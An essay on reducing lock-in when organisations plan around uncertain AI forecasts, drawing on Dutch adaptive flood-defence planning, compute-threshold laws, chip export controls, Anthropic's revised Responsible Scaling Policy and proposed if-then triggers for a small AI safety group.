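Lock-in occurs when an organisation makes a commitment that is difficult or impossible to undo if the forecast behind it changes. Forecasters can revise a date in an afternoon, but organisations that planned around it may need years to adjust because they have already hired staff, chosen allies and made promises.

| Commitment | Why it is hard to undo | More reversible version | What that costs |
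|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hired for one purpose | Their skills may not suit another plan, and dismissals hurt everyone's morale | Fixed-term contracts, or people who can do several jobs | Higher pay, or slower work |
| An abandoned degree | The place and the funding may have gone | A year's leave of absence | A deadline for going back |
| Abandoned savings | Nobody can buy back the lost years of growth | Saving a smaller amount | Less to spend or give now |
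| An alliance with one party or company | Its rivals remember | Working with several | Less access to any of them |
| A law with a fixed number | The legislature has to vote again | A number that a regulator reviews every year | More uncertainty and more lobbying |
| A public pledge | Supporters treat a change as a betrayal | A pledge that says when it may change | Fewer people rely on it |

Paying more for an option that is easier to reverse is worthwhile if the plan is likely enough to change. Suppose a group can hire a campaigner for a year on a fixed-term contract for £60,000 or in a permanent post for £54,000. If its plan changes, ending the permanent post costs £30,000 in redundancy pay and legal fees. The fixed-term contract is cheaper on average when the chance of a change is above 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates several times in 2026, so a group that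 follows its forecasts should probably pay more for the fixed-term contract.

Individuals also make choices that are hard to reverse. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) lists things that people worried about AI say to each other, including "No point in saving for retirement." Someone who saves £3,000 a year from age 30 to 35 and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation will have about £75,000 from those savings at 65. Not saving would free up £15,000 to spend over those five years, which is a poor trade unless the person is very confident that transformative AI will arrive soon.

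The tradeoffs of alliances are harder to estimate. In his Forethought essay, Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please those who now control governments and companies. A group that softens its position to win over one administration benefits if transformative AI arrives during that administration. If it arrives in 2035, the group will have to explain the compromise to different officials.

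### Adaptive pathways

Dutch water engineers face a similar problem, because they have to plan dikes and barriers without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, explain how the Netherlands' Delta Programme, which protects the country from floods and water shortages, uses a method called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Like robust decision making, it doesn't depend on a single forecast, but it concentrates on the order of decisions:

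1. Act now, choosing measures that are useful in most futures and keep later options open.
2. Name the conditions in which each measure would stop meeting its goal. A dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by a metre, for example.
3. Prepare the next measure. Count back from the point of failure by the time it takes to study, prepare and build the replacement, which gives the last moment to decide.
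4. Choose signals that will arrive before that moment, and decide who will watch for them.

The second step makes the plan less sensitive to new forecasts. If scientists revise their estimate of sea-level rise, the dike still fails at one metre, and only the expected date changes. An AI safety group could write that its two-year fellowship stops being useful once a leading AI company has automated its own research. If closing the fellowship and moving the staff takes nine months, and the group thinks automation could come in December 2027, it has to decide by March 2027.

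Haasnoot and colleagues want signals that are measurable, early and seldom wrong. The signals should also convince the people who have to act, and connect to an institution with the power to do so. These aims conflict. Global sea level gives an earlier signal than flood damage, which depends on many other things, but officials find flood damage more convincing. For AI, the length of task that models can complete is an early signal. A serious accident would persuade more people, but it might come when little time was left to act.

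Some indicators show a clear trend much earlier than others. In simulations of a future with 4°C of warming by 2100, half of the series showed a statistically clear trend in summer rainfall shortages by some point between 2025 and 2035. The trend in average summer river flow became clear about ten years later.

Haasnoot and colleagues suggest treating a trend as a strong signal if there is less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing it by luck, and as a weak one if the chance is up to 25 per cent. A weak signal justifies research and preparation, but a strong one is usually needed before building something expensive. They allow exceptions when waiting would be too dangerous. When signs appeared that the sea might rise faster than the Delta Programme had assumed, the programme ordered more research but did not yet change its plan.

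The method has only a short track record as a guide to monitoring. The Delta Programme had just designed its monitoring system in 2018, and Haasnoot and colleagues called the work experimental. Sea level also changes slowly enough for engineers to collect decades of measurements, but AI changes faster. At the pace described in METR's assessment of Anthropic, AI can improve a good deal in the 11 weeks the assessment took.

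### Compute thresholds and export controls

Some proposed AI laws would apply to any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The Future Society's 2023 proposal started at a threshold that Llama 2 had already passed. Developers of models above it would have needed outside audits and strong cybersecurity, and would have had to withdraw any model they couldn't show to be trustworthy. If a legislature had passed the proposal, regulators would soon have had to choose between recalling models that had caused no catastrophe and ignoring the law.

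A fixed threshold can also become too high. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a law that started at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. A legislature could instead specify the danger developers must test for, let a regulator set the threshold, and make the threshold lapse after two years unless the regulator renews it. Companies would lobby at every renewal, and a weak regulator might give in, but an obviously outdated law is also easy to attack.

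US controls on advanced chip exports to China are harder to reverse. Ord thinks they may well have backfired by 2035, because China would by then have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. He writes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

Suppose the controls do 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives before 2030 and 5 units of harm if it arrives in 2035. They are worth having if the chance of arrival before 2030 is above one in three. Nobody knows the true figures. Ord describes a possibility but doesn't estimate how much of China's progress the controls would explain, and China already wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed.

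A review in 2035 would come too late, because lifting the controls then would not close the Chinese factories. Under the Dutch method, officials would say now what would make the controls stop working, such as Chinese factories producing enough good chips to train a leading model. They would then track the factories' output and have the next policy ready, perhaps an agreement with China on inspecting large data centres. One drawback of publishing the condition is that Chinese companies would know what to aim for.

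### Anthropic's if-then commitments

AI companies also plan with triggers, using if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, it will either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

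Anthropic sorted safeguards into levels, described in detail the level it expected to need next, and left the higher ones mostly undefined. It also gave the impression that it would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. From the second version of its policy onwards, a footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

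In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it began applying its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring security at that level to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its change log. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, thinks that security against the company's own skilled employees was never realistic in the time available. Even so, relaxing a standard just as it comes into force gives outsiders a reason to doubt that the company will keep the next one.

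In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
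- Governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness.
- One company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had written that the highest level of security for a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

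Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, so staff had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It replaced the threshold two weeks later.

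The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes nonbinding safety goals, which it grades in public, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics replied to Karnofsky that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company, and another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders consider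 the commitments broken, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

One critic estimated that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans that relied on testing models and getting companies or governments to respond to the results. Another reader thought this was too high. If the true share was even half that, a large part of the field depended on promises that companies could rewrite.

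Karnofsky and his critics disagree most about what a pause would have achieved. He thinks that while the evidence was ambiguous, most people would have seen one company's pause as crying wolf, and less careful competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act, but they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They disliked the change at first, then concluded that honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

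The Dutch method suggests a different fault in the original design. Anthropic tied one very demanding action to one uncertain signal and had no detailed plan for the levels above. It could have committed to less demanding actions in response to a weaker signal, such as paying for outside tests or briefing governments.

The new threshold may be just as hard to judge. It covers models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled has a wide margin of error and uses a later period for comparison.

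### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In mid-2025, Valentine proposed that if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today", the AI safety community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compared this trigger to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell shares automatically if their price falls too far.

Valentine believes AI is a real danger but suspects that emotional distress makes it constantly seem more urgent than it is. Valentine argues that the community has tried to frighten people into action for about twenty years. That makes sense in an emergency, but when a danger develops slowly over decades, it leaves everyone exhausted and no safer. Valentine offers the psychological explanation as a guess and admits that it would be hard to disprove.

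The first reader to object pointed out that most people with fairly short timelines expected transformative AI between 2032 and 2037, so reaching the end of 2028 without it would not contradict about 80 per cent of recorded forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, replying in the same discussion, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at only 50 per cent.

When a forecast is spread over many years, the estimated chance for the next few years can rise after an early date passes without the event. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance of AI as good as top human experts during the current presidential term and 35 per cent for the next. If the current term ends without it and nothing else changes, the chance for the next term rises to 35/72, or 49 per cent. Someone who relaxed in January 2029 because nothing had happened would do so at the start of what this forecast implies is the riskiest term.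 Other evidence would also have arrived by then, and it might point to a much later date.

Readers suggested better signals than the date: whether companies build the enormous data centres planned for 2027 and 2028, whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues keep growing, and whether better algorithms keep appearing once companies can't expand computing power as fast. Revenue gives no reason to relax so far, since Anthropic's has grown even faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

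Another reader noted that a quiet 2028 would be some evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very little about how dangerous it will be. Valentine answered the first objection by saying that people who won't reconsider for a decade may find new reasons to wait when it ends. That is a fair challenge to anyone with a broad forecast. An organisation can partly address it by reviewing its staff's workload and morale every year, since exhausted people do poor work whichever forecast is right.

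### Two triggers for a small organisation

Suppose an organisation has ten staff and a reserve of £1.5 million. It runs a two-year fellowship for future officials, has a small team advising current ones, and plans for automated AI research around 2031. It needs six months to move people from one kind of work to another. In December 2026 it adopts two triggers:

| | AI is arriving earlier | AI is arriving later |
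|---|---|---|
| Measure | Two independent teams each estimate that a leading company's AI is improving at least 2.5 times as fast as in 2024–25 | No independent estimate is above 1.5 times, and the length of coding task AI can complete has doubled fewer than twice in 18 months |
| Date | First day of each quarter until the end of 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Person responsible | Research director | Chair of trustees |
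| Action | Within 14 days, cancel the next fellowship intake, move six people to advising officials and release £500,000 for a year's work | By March 2029, extend the fellowship to three years, shrink the advisory team and publish what the forecast got wrong |

The later trigger depends on the pace of AI progress as well as the date. The AI Futures Project expected the length of coding tasks AI can complete to double every 4 to 4.5 months, which would mean at least four doublings in 18 months. Fewer than two would show a clear slowdown. If neither trigger's conditions hold at the end of 2028, the organisation keeps its plan and sets new triggers.

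METR's November estimate of about 2 times is too low to set off the first trigger, but the organisation can treat it as a weak signal. The research director could draft the emergency plan now, ask officials what help they would want, and make sure new contracts allow staff to change roles. These steps take a few weeks of work and shorten the six months.

Requiring two estimates prevents some false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real change. Suppose each team has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a speed-up that hasn't happened, and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one. If their errors are independent, waiting for both teams cuts false alarms to 4 per cent but misses 36 per cent of real changes. Acting on either team's report misses only 4 per cent of real changes but raises false alarms to 36 per cent. A single estimate should therefore be enough for cheap preparation. It should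 also be enough for the full switch if being late would do far more harm than losing one fellowship intake. Two teams that study the same company's data will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second report adds less than it does in this example.

### How triggers fail

Some triggers are too vague. People who disagree about AI in 2028 will also disagree about whether it "feels basically like" 2025, and Anthropic found that even long technical tests left room for argument. The organisation can check a trigger's wording by giving two outsiders some past evidence, such as METR's report, and asking whether the trigger should have fired. If they disagree, it needs to rewrite the trigger.

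Other triggers fire too late. An organisation that needs six months to change course could lose three of them if it checks its triggers only once a quarter. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, revised its forecast five days after METR's report. Any member of staff should be able to demand a check within a week. If good evidence won't arrive early enough, the organisation has to act on weaker evidence or choose a plan it can change faster.

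People also ignore triggers that fire, especially if they would lose by admitting it. A research director who spent years building the fellowship may find reasons to doubt both estimates. An organisation can reduce this risk by making the action automatic after 14 days unless the trustees vote to stop it and publish their reasons. Hermans and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. An organisation that can't answer those questions for a trigger probably won't act on it.

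Attention to monitoring also fades. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that without steady funding, monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Some people involved in the Delta Programme saw little need for a system of signals, because officials already reviewed the plans every six years. Mengesha adds that false alarms make people want to relax the standards, so a badly chosen trigger can discredit the good ones.

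### The case for binding oneself

An organisation that can reverse everything will struggle to persuade anyone to rely on it. A fellow won't leave a secure job for a programme that may close next quarter, and a company won't slow down just because a competitor says it might slow down too. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a shared fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though they all wanted to cooperate. Firm promises can reduce one source of this doubt, uncertainty about what others will do.

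Anthropic's experience also shows that a public promise can change what an organisation does. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed many teams to cooperate, and the public goal gave them a reason to. He thinks such goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. The policy's higher levels were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time.

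He concludes that companies should make fewer rigid promises. But a company that makes only promises it expects to be convenient gives outsiders little protection in the cases that worry them most. Binding promises make most sense when an organisation can foresee the temptation to break them and knows what it will later want to have done. A charity can safely promise to publish its failed forecasts, or never to spend the money it needs for core staff on anything else. An AI company knows much less about which safeguards a model will need in 2030, so it should commit to a procedure, such as outside review and six months' notice before it weakens any standard. The biologists who met at Asilomar did something similar when they tied each experiment to a level of containment that they could later relax.

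Mengesha proposes a public register in which companies and governments would file their if-then plans and post bonds, which they would forfeit if they didn't act when a trigger is met. The bonds could make the plans harder to abandon, but they would have to be large. If a company would gain £100 million by ignoring its trigger, and had a 50 per cent chance of forfeiting its bond, the bond would have to exceed £200 million to remove the incentive. Companies have little reason to volunteer for that, so governments would probably have to require it.

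A small group can do this more cheaply. If it raises money for an emergency in 2027, it can place the money with an independent trustee, who releases it only if the earlier trigger fires and otherwise returns it to the donors at the end of 2028. The group could not use the money in the meantime, but donors who got their money back would have less reason to ignore its next appeal.
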